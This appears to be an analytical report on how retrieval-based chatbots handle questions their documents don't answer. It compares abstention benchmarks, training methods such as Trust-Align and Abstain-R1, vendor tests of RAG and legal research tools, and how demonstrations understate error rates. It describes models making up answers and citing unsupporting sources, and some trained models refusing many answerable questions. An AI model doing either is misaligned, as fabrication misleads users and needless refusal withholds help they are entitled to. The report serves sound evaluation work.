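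Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The published rates for the other eight models imply an average fall of about 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. The harm from a first search is therefore modest for most of these models, whereas the gain in *DeclineCraft* is large and appears in almost every configuration.

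The difference in questions probably explains much of the disagreement. The wording alone shows that a question about who won a future World Cup has no known answer, so search only adds text that could mislead the model. When asked where the Star of Bethlehem is located, GPT-4o-mini without search answered that it isn't a physical star that can be found in the sky today. With search, it named a silver star in the Church of the Nativity. A question about copper horse armour has no such flaw, so a model may need to read the documents to find that they don't cover it.

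The document collections differ too. Wikipedia covers so many subjects that a search can find something loosely related to almost any question. The Minecraft wiki is narrower, and a list of the game's horse armour makes it easier to notice when a type isn't there.

The prompts also differed. Thakur and colleagues included an instruction about declining to answer in every condition, while Xie and colleagues tried one only as a remedy, telling six models that a question might be unanswerable and that they could reply "I don't know". With search, this instruction raised the average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, compared with about 52% for the same models with neither search nor the instruction. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised abstention further, to 63.4%.

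Finally, the two teams differed in how they graded answers that deny a question's premise. Xie and colleagues counted correcting a false premise as abstention, which is reasonable when the premise is clearly false, such as that tigers lay eggs. If *DeclineCraft* counted denials the same way, its abstention rate without search would be 49.5%, close to the 54.7% in the Apple and Duke study. One search would still raise it to 70.2%, so grading explains the different rates without search better than it explains why search moved them in different directions. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

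*DeclineCraft* is the closer match for the gear shop, because "How long do I have to return a tent?" is a reasonable question that has no answer in the documents.

The two studies do agree about repeated searches. Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19, and its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked when the limit was about seven searches.

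They also found that earlier questions in a conversation affect how a chatbot answers later ones. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions, but not after a run of unanswerable ones. A tester who asks 50 unanswerable questions in a single conversation could therefore make a chatbot look more cautious than it is with customers.

### Passages that state that nobody knows

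Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge to find retrieved passages that gave a reason not to answer, such as a statement that a fact is unknown. When all the passages for an unanswerable question gave such a reason, the six models they examined abstained 89–99% of the time. When none of the passages did, the models abstained only 16–20% of the time. The researchers didn't assign the passages at random, so the questions that had such passages may have been easier to decline anyway.

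These passages are uncommon because people mostly write down what they know. They made up 13–22% of what the search returned for unanswerable questions. The researchers added ten artificial documents per question, each explaining why the information was unavailable, but the average abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the search may have ranked the new documents too low, or that other passages may have outnumbered them.

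A shop could be more precise by adding a line to its returns policy saying that the policy gives no return period for tents and that customers should ask at the till. The line would be in the same document as the sleeping-bag rule, so a search is likely to find both. But the shop would first have to know about the gap, and it could then write the missing rule instead.

### Newer and larger models

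The choice of model makes a large difference in *DeclineCraft*. These are some of the results with one search:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Attempts answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
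| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | 99.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 mini abstained more than twice as often.

Neither size nor release date predicted which models would abstain. Thakur and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Abstention had a correlation of −0.24 with size across the 20 models with published weights, and −0.16 with release date across all 27. Neither correlation was statistically significant, though a moderate relationship could go undetected in samples this small. Accuracy, however, rose with size, with a correlation of 0.60.

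Newer models do better if premise denials count as abstentions, with a correlation of 0.47 between release date and the combined rate. They give direct answers less often than older models, but some do so by denying that the thing asked about exists. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' training data. Adding one might reduce denials, but the researchers haven't tested this.

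Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. Without documents, turning it on lowered the average abstention rate by 14 percentage points across the 13 models that allow the choice. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. With one search, the average hardly changed because the rate rose by 11.6 points on average for the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 for the other seven. An operator who switches reasoning on should therefore test the chatbot again.

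The commercial models in this comparison were all cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The results are good evidence that recently released models can still fail to abstain, but weaker evidence about the most capable commercial models.

### What a stricter instruction can do

The main *DeclineCraft* prompt allowed models to answer from their own knowledge. A shop that wants answers only from its documents can forbid this, which makes a very large difference.

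In a side test, Thakur and colleagues used the *RefusalBench* prompt, which tells a model to answer only from the supplied text. They gave nine configurations a single passage for each of 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the researchers' own prompt, the models had declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones.

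Many of those extra refusals were reasonable, because the single passage contained the answer for only 46% of the answerable questions. A better search could prevent some of them by finding the right passage more often. It may therefore work best to combine a strict instruction, to limit made-up answers, with a good search, to limit needless refusals. The side test can't confirm this, since five or ten passages would also bring in more near-misses.

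Other researchers have found prompting less reliable. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) report that models became overly sensitive to the prompt, with some refusing far too often and others answering too readily. The models Chen and colleagues tested also often answered despite an instruction to decline.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

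An instruction to abstain works much better when the answer is missing than when a passage gives a wrong one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. In the "missing" version, all five passages ranked highly in the search but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, he replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type, then mixed that passage with four that lacked the answer. For a question about who sang a song, he changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer".

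The models had to fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain". When the prompt also told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. But they answered an average of 41.6% of the questions with a misleading passage, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted name.

The form probably contributed to the first result. Even without the added instruction, the models answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, the instruction cut the rate from 26.7% to 1.0%. Making a model record its decision in a separate field may be a useful precaution on its own, though Setiawan didn't test the models without the form.

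The second result mostly concerns a different fault, answering from wrong information, which an outdated returns page would also cause. Telling the model to abstain when information is missing doesn't help it notice when information is wrong. The tent question falls between these two cases, because the sleeping-bag rule is accurate but can look like an answer.

Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient only slightly lowered the answer rate with misleading passages, to 37.8%. Setiawan then asked each question a second time without passages. The system abstained if the model was at least 50% confident in its answer from memory and that answer disagreed with the one from the passages. This cut the answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but the system also abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the model had answered correctly from sound passages.

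A second version used an entailment model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It let through 14.0% of the questions with misleading passages and abstained on 31.0% of those the model had previously answered correctly.

Both checks are badly suited to private rules. If a customer asked about returning a sleeping bag, the model might answer "30 days" from memory with some confidence, and the check would block the correct answer of 14 days. Setiawan presents the checks as ways to study the problem and doesn't recommend deploying them. The largest model he tested had 8 billion parameters, and misleading passages may affect larger models less.

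### Training a model to decline

Developers can also change the model itself. Song and colleagues designed a training method called Trust-Align. They combined questions with various sets of relevant and irrelevant documents, making about 70,000 combinations, and had a small model answer them. It made errors on about 40,000. From the worst of these, the researchers made 19,000 pairs, each with a bad reply and a better one. If the documents didn't contain the answer, the better reply was a refusal.

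They then trained other models to make the better reply in each pair more likely than the bad one. The bad replies included needless refusals as well as unsupported answers, so the training discouraged both. In the researchers' own tests, it made the models better at deciding whether to answer or refuse, for every combination of model family and dataset.

The models balanced abstaining and answering much less well on *DeclineCraft*. With one search, Trust-Align raised a 3-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

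The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align, which trains models to use only the documents, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. This difference explains only a small part of the refusals, because the smaller model refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions, while the search missed the right passage for only 63 of the 700.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more points. Apart from a point for correct formatting, their scheme was:

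| Question | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without one | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

This scheme treats abstention very differently from the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong answer. Suppose the model is certain that it would answer wrongly, and that the question has a probability a of being answerable. Guessing earns 0. Abstaining, even with a perfect explanation ready, earns:

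a × (−1) + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 − 2a

This is below 0 whenever a is more than 0.5, so the scheme rewards guessing on any question that is probably answerable, even when the model doesn't know the answer. It teaches the model to recognise when a question has no answer, but not when the model doesn't know the answer.

On the researchers' own test, which had no search step, training raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy improved from 48.8% to 57.2%. Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

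On *DeclineCraft*, Abstain-R1 abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Most of its improvement came from its prompt. With the benchmark's standard prompt, the untrained model abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. With Abstain-R1's prompt, it abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training then raised abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3. That is a much better trade-off than Trust-Align's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions, so a shop might do as well by choosing a different model.

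## What outside tests of commercial products found

A small shop will probably buy a finished product rather than choose a language model and build a search engine around it. The vendor will have chosen most of the parts and may not disclose how they work. Experiments on separate models and prompts can't show how such a product will behave, so a few groups have tested whole products by asking them questions as a customer would.

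### Three products with the same documents

The test most like the gear shop's problem comes from a company that sells one of the products tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, published in August 2026 by Alden Do Rosario, Hussein Younes and Felipe Pires of CustomGPT.ai, compared the company's product with OpenAI's and Google's tools for answering from uploaded files.

The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set, SimpleQA-Verified, and collected one web page for each. They loaded all the pages into each of the three products and asked every question three times, starting a new session each time. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the same questions without giving it any documents.

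They checked the pages and found that 18 lacked the fact the question asked for. They left those pages as they were and used the 18 questions as canaries.

A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, first sorted the replies into answers and abstentions. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash) then graded the answers by majority vote. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the name of the product.

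| Product | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Canary questions answered | Over-refusals | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | about 1.9% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | about 0.2% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | about 9.8% | 0.767 |

Over-refusal rates can be calculated from the paper's figures, although the paper does not report them. CustomGPT.ai, for example, declined to answer 289 times when the pages contained the answer.

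A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Gemini, which answered nearly every question, including the canaries. Of the two cautious products, OpenAI's declined almost as many canaries as CustomGPT.ai's but made about a fifth as many needless refusals.

All three products did far better than GPT-5.4 without documents, which was right on 34.0% of the questions it answered. Documents therefore prevented many wrong answers, even in the product that almost never declined to answer.

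### How a correct answer loses four points

The penalty score subtracts k = 4 points for each wrong answer. Any answer to a canary question also loses 4 points, even if it is true.

Gemini's score shows the effect. It was correct on 0.968 of its replies and declined 0.002, which leaves 0.030 wrong. Without the special rule for canaries, its score would be:

0.968 − 4 × 0.030 = 0.848

Gemini answered 53 of the 54 canary trials (18 questions asked three times), and 33 of those answers were correct. Under the canary rule, each of the 33 goes from +1 to −4, a loss of 5 points. Spread over 3,000 replies, that comes to:

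33 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.055

Subtracting this from 0.848 gives 0.793, the published score. The other two products gave 6 correct canary answers each and lost only 0.010.

The canary rule, which counts correct answers to canaries as violations, doesn't change the order of the products at a penalty of k = 4, but it does change which one comes first at k = 1. There, OpenAI leads Gemini by 0.925 to 0.916 with the rule, while Gemini would lead by about 0.938 to 0.929 without it. The paper reports that OpenAI's product comes first at every penalty from 1 to 9, but at the low end this result depends on the rule.

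Gemini's other 20 canary answers were wrong, which is a problem even for someone who sees no harm in a true but unsupported answer. These errors made up 38% of its canary answers, while only about 2% of its answers to the other questions were wrong. The canaries were 1.8% of the test but produced more than a fifth of Gemini's errors. These results are for questions about public facts, where what a model learned in training is most useful.

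### How well the study holds up

The researchers acknowledge their conflict of interest. They respond that the judges did not know which product wrote each answer, that anyone can recompute the results from the published logs, and that their own product does not lead on the main score. It came last of the three, although the difference between it and Gemini was not statistically significant.

However, CustomGPT.ai's product had the lowest canary rate, and the paper features that measure prominently. The team had also run all 18 canaries in trial runs before the main test, so it could have known which measures would favour its product. Outsiders can check the figures against the published logs, but the team still influenced which figures the paper stressed.

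The canaries have the advantage that nobody designed them, so they were not written to look unanswerable. Each had a page that was probably about the right subject but lacked the fact, and the tent question has the same form. The drawback is that there are only 18 canaries.

Repeating the questions three times adds little information, because the products mostly behaved the same way each time. The paper treats the 54 trials as independent and gives a 95% interval of 9.0% to 28.7% for CustomGPT.ai's canary rate. If each question counts once, the interval is about 6% to 39% for CustomGPT.ai, which answered 3 of 18 canaries, and about 9% to 45% for OpenAI, which answered 4. The study therefore can't rank those two products on canaries, as the researchers point out. Gemini's interval would still start at about 82%, so its difference from the others is real on these questions.

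The products also received different instructions. OpenAI's and Google's products got a message with instructions to rely on the documents and wording to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, and its standing instruction left out the part about declining. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, in the logs. They argue that it put their own product at a disadvantage, and that product declined most often even without the instruction. That is a fair reply to a charge of favouritism, but the abstention rates still do not come from equal conditions. Gemini's result is more striking because it answered the canaries despite having instructions for declining. The researchers did not use a stricter instruction that was available, so the study can't show whether it would have helped.

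The judges agreed unanimously on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. This is much higher than the agreement on support checks, probably because it is easier to compare a short answer with a known correct one. A daily usage limit stopped one judge from casting 815 votes. The researchers corrected the resulting bias by collecting the missing votes the next day, which changed 12 grades, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai. The canary rates depend on GPT-5.4 nano, not the panel, labelling each reply as an answer or an abstention, and the paper reports no comparison of its labels with human ones. Replies that partly decline, which caused trouble in the Korean policy study, could have received either label.

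The products' results may differ partly because of how they search. In the logs, 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 needless refusals came after its search returned no sources, while Gemini's search attached passages to practically every question. CustomGPT.ai's product probably discards weak matches and declines when nothing is left, which helps it with some canaries but also makes it miss answers that the documents contain. The products also used different models. CustomGPT.ai's ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's ran on Gemini 3 Flash because the researchers' account allowed too few requests to the larger Pro model. The study tested particular configurations, so readers can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from the model, the search or the instruction.

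### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers began selling chatbots that answer from their databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

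Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in the spring of 2024. The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse the team of keeping only the questions the tools failed. They entered each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, then graded the replies by hand. A grader who had not seen the first labels agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 replies (kappa of 0.77).

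They count a reply as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. A correct reply that cites nothing counts as incomplete, as does a refusal. The sources must also be good law, so a chatbot that accurately repeated a ruling since overturned by a higher court would fail, even though it would pass an ordinary support check.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
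|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer who received a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about twice as likely to be misled. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents.

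According to Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool had access to every document needed to answer the questions, so these rates do not measure how the tools handle questions their documents could not answer. Many of the errors came from misreading a source or finding the wrong one. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's statement to the court, and stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. Poor reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and poor search contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

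The test of Ask Practical Law AI comes closer to showing what a chatbot does when its documents lack the answer, because the product searches only guides and articles written by the publisher's own lawyers. The researchers attribute its many incomplete replies to this narrow collection. Given the documents it had, it was often right to decline, but it still hallucinated on 17% of the questions.

### Questions built on a mistake

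Twenty-two of the Stanford questions assumed something false about the law. One asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate a person's right to due process. Lexis+ AI replied, citing cases, that negligence cannot violate this right, although intentional interference can.

The best reply to a question that contains a mistake corrects the mistake and cites an authority. For these questions only, the researchers also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. The tools did better on these questions than on any other type. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the mistake, while Ask Practical Law AI usually declined to answer.

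This result is encouraging for false premises, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a question about returning a tent. A legal database often contains the ruling that proves a premise wrong, which gives the tool a reason to object, but the shop's documents contain nothing that shows whether a tent has a return period. The lenient rule for refusals may also explain part of the high score, especially for Ask Practical Law AI.

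Another exchange in the paper is more like the tent question. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real Virginia case with an opinion by another judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The link worked, so the citation was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's narrow sense.

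### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, pointed out that the executive's "nearly zero" claim, which the researchers had quoted against Ask Practical Law AI, was about the omitted tool. In a statement reproduced by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research in cases and statutes.

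Both objections were fair. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the products they had already tested.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never asked. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each reply and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Both 90% and 42% can be right if the questions were different enough. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, such as those on which courts disagree, because lawyers most need research on these. They did not claim to estimate the error rate in daily use, and noted that only the vendors know what customers ask.

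LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its competitor and restated its claim as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The answer about Judge Wilgarten would meet that standard, so the claim covers much less than a lawyer might assume. The company had released a new version of the product by then.

The 2024 rates describe earlier versions of the products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution for this reason, and according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* page, the product took that name in February 2026. Researchers still cite the old figures, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) did in October. That paper also mentions a federal case from the same month in which someone admitted filing claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The case shows that unchecked output from these tools still reaches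 the courts, though a single case can't provide an error rate.

### Does this law exist?

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer independent study, tested Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that compare the laws of all 50 US states, using questions about laws that may not exist. Each of the 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a state had a certain kind of unemployment insurance provision. The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

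| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |

Westlaw's product often reported provisions that did not exist. When asked whether Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited sections about other kinds of recovery. Lexis+ AI instead missed most of the provisions that did exist, so its reports could lead a lawyer to believe that a state had no such law. This resembles premise denial, although the law was available to find.

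The results have several caveats. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time, 12 of its 24 answers changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA, a research tool that the paper compares with the products.

The answer key had gaps as well. STARA appeared to have invented 181 provisions, but the researchers checked the statutes and found that 135 of them were real. The government's lawyers had missed these in a survey that takes a team more than six months. The researchers corrected STARA's score from 83% to 92%, but they checked the commercial tools on only three types of question, where 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent inventions and 3 of LexisNexis's 8 were real. Gaps in the key therefore do not fully explain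 Westlaw's tendency to say yes, but they leave its exact accuracy uncertain. The lawyers' omissions also confirm how hard it is to show that something is absent from a large collection.

### Tests that need the vendor's consent

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tests them only with the vendor's approval. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver on up to seven tasks, including answering questions about documents. Vendors chose which tasks to enter. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four tasks and that it beat a group of lawyers in all of them. LexisNexis withdrew from those seven tasks, telling Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

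The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research. Law firms supplied about 200 questions with model answers, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each reply without knowing which product wrote it. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78–81% for accuracy. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

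The largest legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the test, according to LawNext (2025), and vLex withdrew Vincent AI before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw at that stage. This encourages companies to take part, but it also lets them keep poor results private, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Alexi (2025) advertised its own result as independent validation and noted that many well-known companies had stayed out.

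The scoring is a bigger problem for a buyer worried about made-up answers, because a missing response scores 0 for accuracy, the same as a substantively wrong one. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or law, it sometimes admitted this and then answered from its own knowledge, and graders gave it partial marks. A product that stopped after the admission would usually have scored lower.

Newer work does not fill this gap. Vals AI's November 2026 evaluation, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, covers 23 AI models, not products that answer from a fixed set of documents. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Thomson Reuters, in which the company chooses the tasks and tests its own product.

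### Where the tests agree

The tests' scoring rules differ too much to compare products across tests. For example, suppose a chatbot correctly says that a shop accepts tent returns for 30 days, but its documents don't state this and it cites nothing. Two tests could score that answer differently.

| Test | Result for "30 days" | Result for declining |
|---|---|---|
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | −4 points, as a canary | 0 points |
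| Magesh and colleagues | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Vals AI | Up to 60% of the marks | Usually few or no marks |

The Vals AI figure combines full marks for accuracy and presentation with none for sources.

The tests consistently show that an attached source is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, excluding the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's had passages attached. The Stanford team found claims linked to real cases that contradicted them, and Afane and colleagues found real statutes cited for powers they did not grant.

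The tests also show that one overall figure can hide differences in how products handle uncertainty. Two legal tools had the same hallucination rate, although one gave incomplete replies more than three times as often. Three general products scored within a point of each other on the questions they answered, but one of them answered nearly every canary.

These tests don't give the gear shop an error rate for its own chatbot. The legal tests used large professional databases, and the CustomGPT.ai study used public trivia with one page per question. A shop has a few overlapping pages of private rules, which should produce more near-misses and leave the model with less relevant knowledge of its own to draw on. The chatbot's instruction may matter just as much, as it did in Mohammadi's test, so a shop considering the Gemini product can't tell from the 98% result how many canaries it would answer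 under a strict instruction.

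## Why vendor demonstrations seldom show this behaviour

Many buyers first see a chatbot in a vendor's demonstration, where a salesperson types in questions and the chatbot gives quick, correct replies with links to their sources. A gear shop owner could watch it answer ten such questions and still not know what it will tell a customer about returning a tent.

### What a demonstration is for

Vendors can reasonably argue that a demonstration is meant to show what the product does and whether it suits the buyer. The shop's owner wants to see that the chatbot can read the kind of documents the shop uses, run on its website and pass a customer to staff. Asking about a tent rule that is missing from the documents does little to help the owner check those things.

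The vendor also doesn't have the shop's documents yet, so it can't know that the returns policy omits tents. A good result on the vendor's sample documents might not carry over to the shop's, since GPT-4o's abstention rate in PolicyBench varied widely between subjects under the same prompt.

In some products, such as Copilot Studio, the customer also decides how strictly the chatbot should keep to its documents. A vendor can fairly argue that a customer who allows answers from general knowledge has accepted that the documents won't support some of them.

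But the argument about settings also gives the buyer a reason to test. A vendor could demonstrate a permissive setting, which produces fuller answers, and then recommend a strict one for daily use. The buyer would not have seen how many customers the strict setting leaves without an answer, or how many made-up answers it still gives.

*How to Evaluate AI Marketing Agent Vendors* (Sethu, 2026), a blog post for the AI sales company Docket, describes the usual vendor demonstration as rehearsed, with "pre-loaded questions". It advises buyers to ignore the vendor's sample questions and ask something outside the FAQ, such as an unusual pricing case. According to the post, a good agent will answer from approved knowledge, pass the question to a person, or admit that it can't answer. Sethu is promoting a rival product and gives no data on how common scripted demonstrations are, but the advice is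 sound and easy to follow.

One off-script question isn't enough to rule out this behaviour. If a chatbot makes up answers to 40% of the questions its documents don't cover, it will handle any one of them properly 60% of the time. Its chance of getting through five unrelated ones without making anything up is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

### Where a demonstration differs from a test

The biggest difference is the choice of questions. Even with no intent to deceive, a vendor who writes questions from the documents will ask only about facts they contain. Adding more such questions makes the error rate more precise, but only for questions the documents answer.

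Even real customers' questions would often fail to expose the problem in a short session. Suppose that the documents can't answer one question in ten, and that the chatbot makes up an answer to 40% of those. Then 4% of all questions get a made-up answer. The chance of seeing at least one in ten randomly chosen questions is:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

About two out of three such demonstrations would therefore show no made-up answers at all.

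A vendor's sample documents are probably cleaner than a real shop's, too. Someone inventing a shop for a demonstration tends to write one returns page that covers every product. A real shop may have an old policy, a newer one that contradicts it, and a rule that only the staff at the till know. Rayeed and colleagues found that a near-miss in the text makes a model more likely to guess. If the sample policy has no separate rule for sleeping bags, the chatbot can't wrongly apply one to tents.

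A salesperson is also likely to ask each question only once, although a language model's replies can vary. Suppose the chatbot makes up a return period in 30% of its replies to the tent question. One try will miss the problem 70% of the time, and five tries will miss it about 17% of the time. Repetition probably matters less than the choice of questions, because the three products in CustomGPT.ai's study mostly behaved the same way on every try, and repeating a question about sleeping bags would not show how the chatbot answers the one about tents.

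### How 2% becomes 5.8%

A vendor can measure an error rate honestly and still mislead a buyer with it. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of the questions that the documents answer, and makes up answers to 40% of the rest. If u is the share of customers' questions that the documents don't answer, the overall error rate E is:

E = 0.02 × (1 − u) + 0.40 × u

If 10% of questions are undocumented:

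E = 0.018 + 0.040 = 0.058

The demonstration, which has no undocumented questions, shows an error rate of 2%. Customers see an error rate of 5.8%, almost three times as high. Undocumented questions make up a tenth of customers' questions but cause about 69% of the errors.

| Share of questions that the documents don't answer | Error rate in the demonstration | Error rate for customers |
|---|---|---|
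| 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 2% | 13.4% |

The numbers are invented, but 40% is realistic for at least one model, since GPT-4o answered 39% of the PolicyBench questions even at its most cautious. The share of questions the shop's pages don't answer is harder to guess, because it depends on what the pages cover and what customers ask.

The same calculation shows how a demonstration can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. Suppose one vendor's chatbot has error rates of 1% on documented questions and 60% on the rest, while a competitor's has rates of 3% and 10%. In a demonstration that uses only documented questions, the first makes a third as many errors. But if 10% of questions are undocumented, its overall error rate is 6.9%, against 3.7% for the competitor's. The competitor's chatbot makes fewer errors overall whenever the documents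 don't answer more than about 4% of questions.

It also shows which improvements are worth paying for. In the original example, halving the error rate on documented questions would lower the overall error rate from 5.8% to 4.9%. Halving the rate of made-up answers would lower it to 3.8%, but the demonstration would look the same.

The formula counts all made-up answers as errors, although some may be true. If a quarter of them were true and the shop considered those harmless, the overall error rate would be 4.8%. The formula also leaves out needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused every question would have an error rate of zero.

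### Vendors' figures that can reward a wrong answer

Tests like Vectara's leaderboard and Google's FACTS benchmark leave out questions the documents don't answer, so their faithfulness scores correspond to the 2% in the shop's example, not the 5.8%.

Figures from live use do include questions the documents don't answer, but a made-up answer can count as a success. For example, a common figure is the resolution rate, often defined as the share of conversations that end without a member of staff taking over. A customer given the made-up answer "14 days" for a tent may thank the chatbot and leave, so the conversation counts as resolved. It would count as unresolved if the chatbot had correctly sent the customer to the till.

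Suppose 1,000 customers each ask one question, and the documents answer 900 of them. Three chatbots all answer those 900 correctly and pass a customer to staff whenever they decline to answer. They differ only in how they handle the other 100.

| Chatbot | Made-up answers | Passed to staff | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains when the answer is missing | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Makes up an answer 40% of the time | 40 | 60 | 94% |
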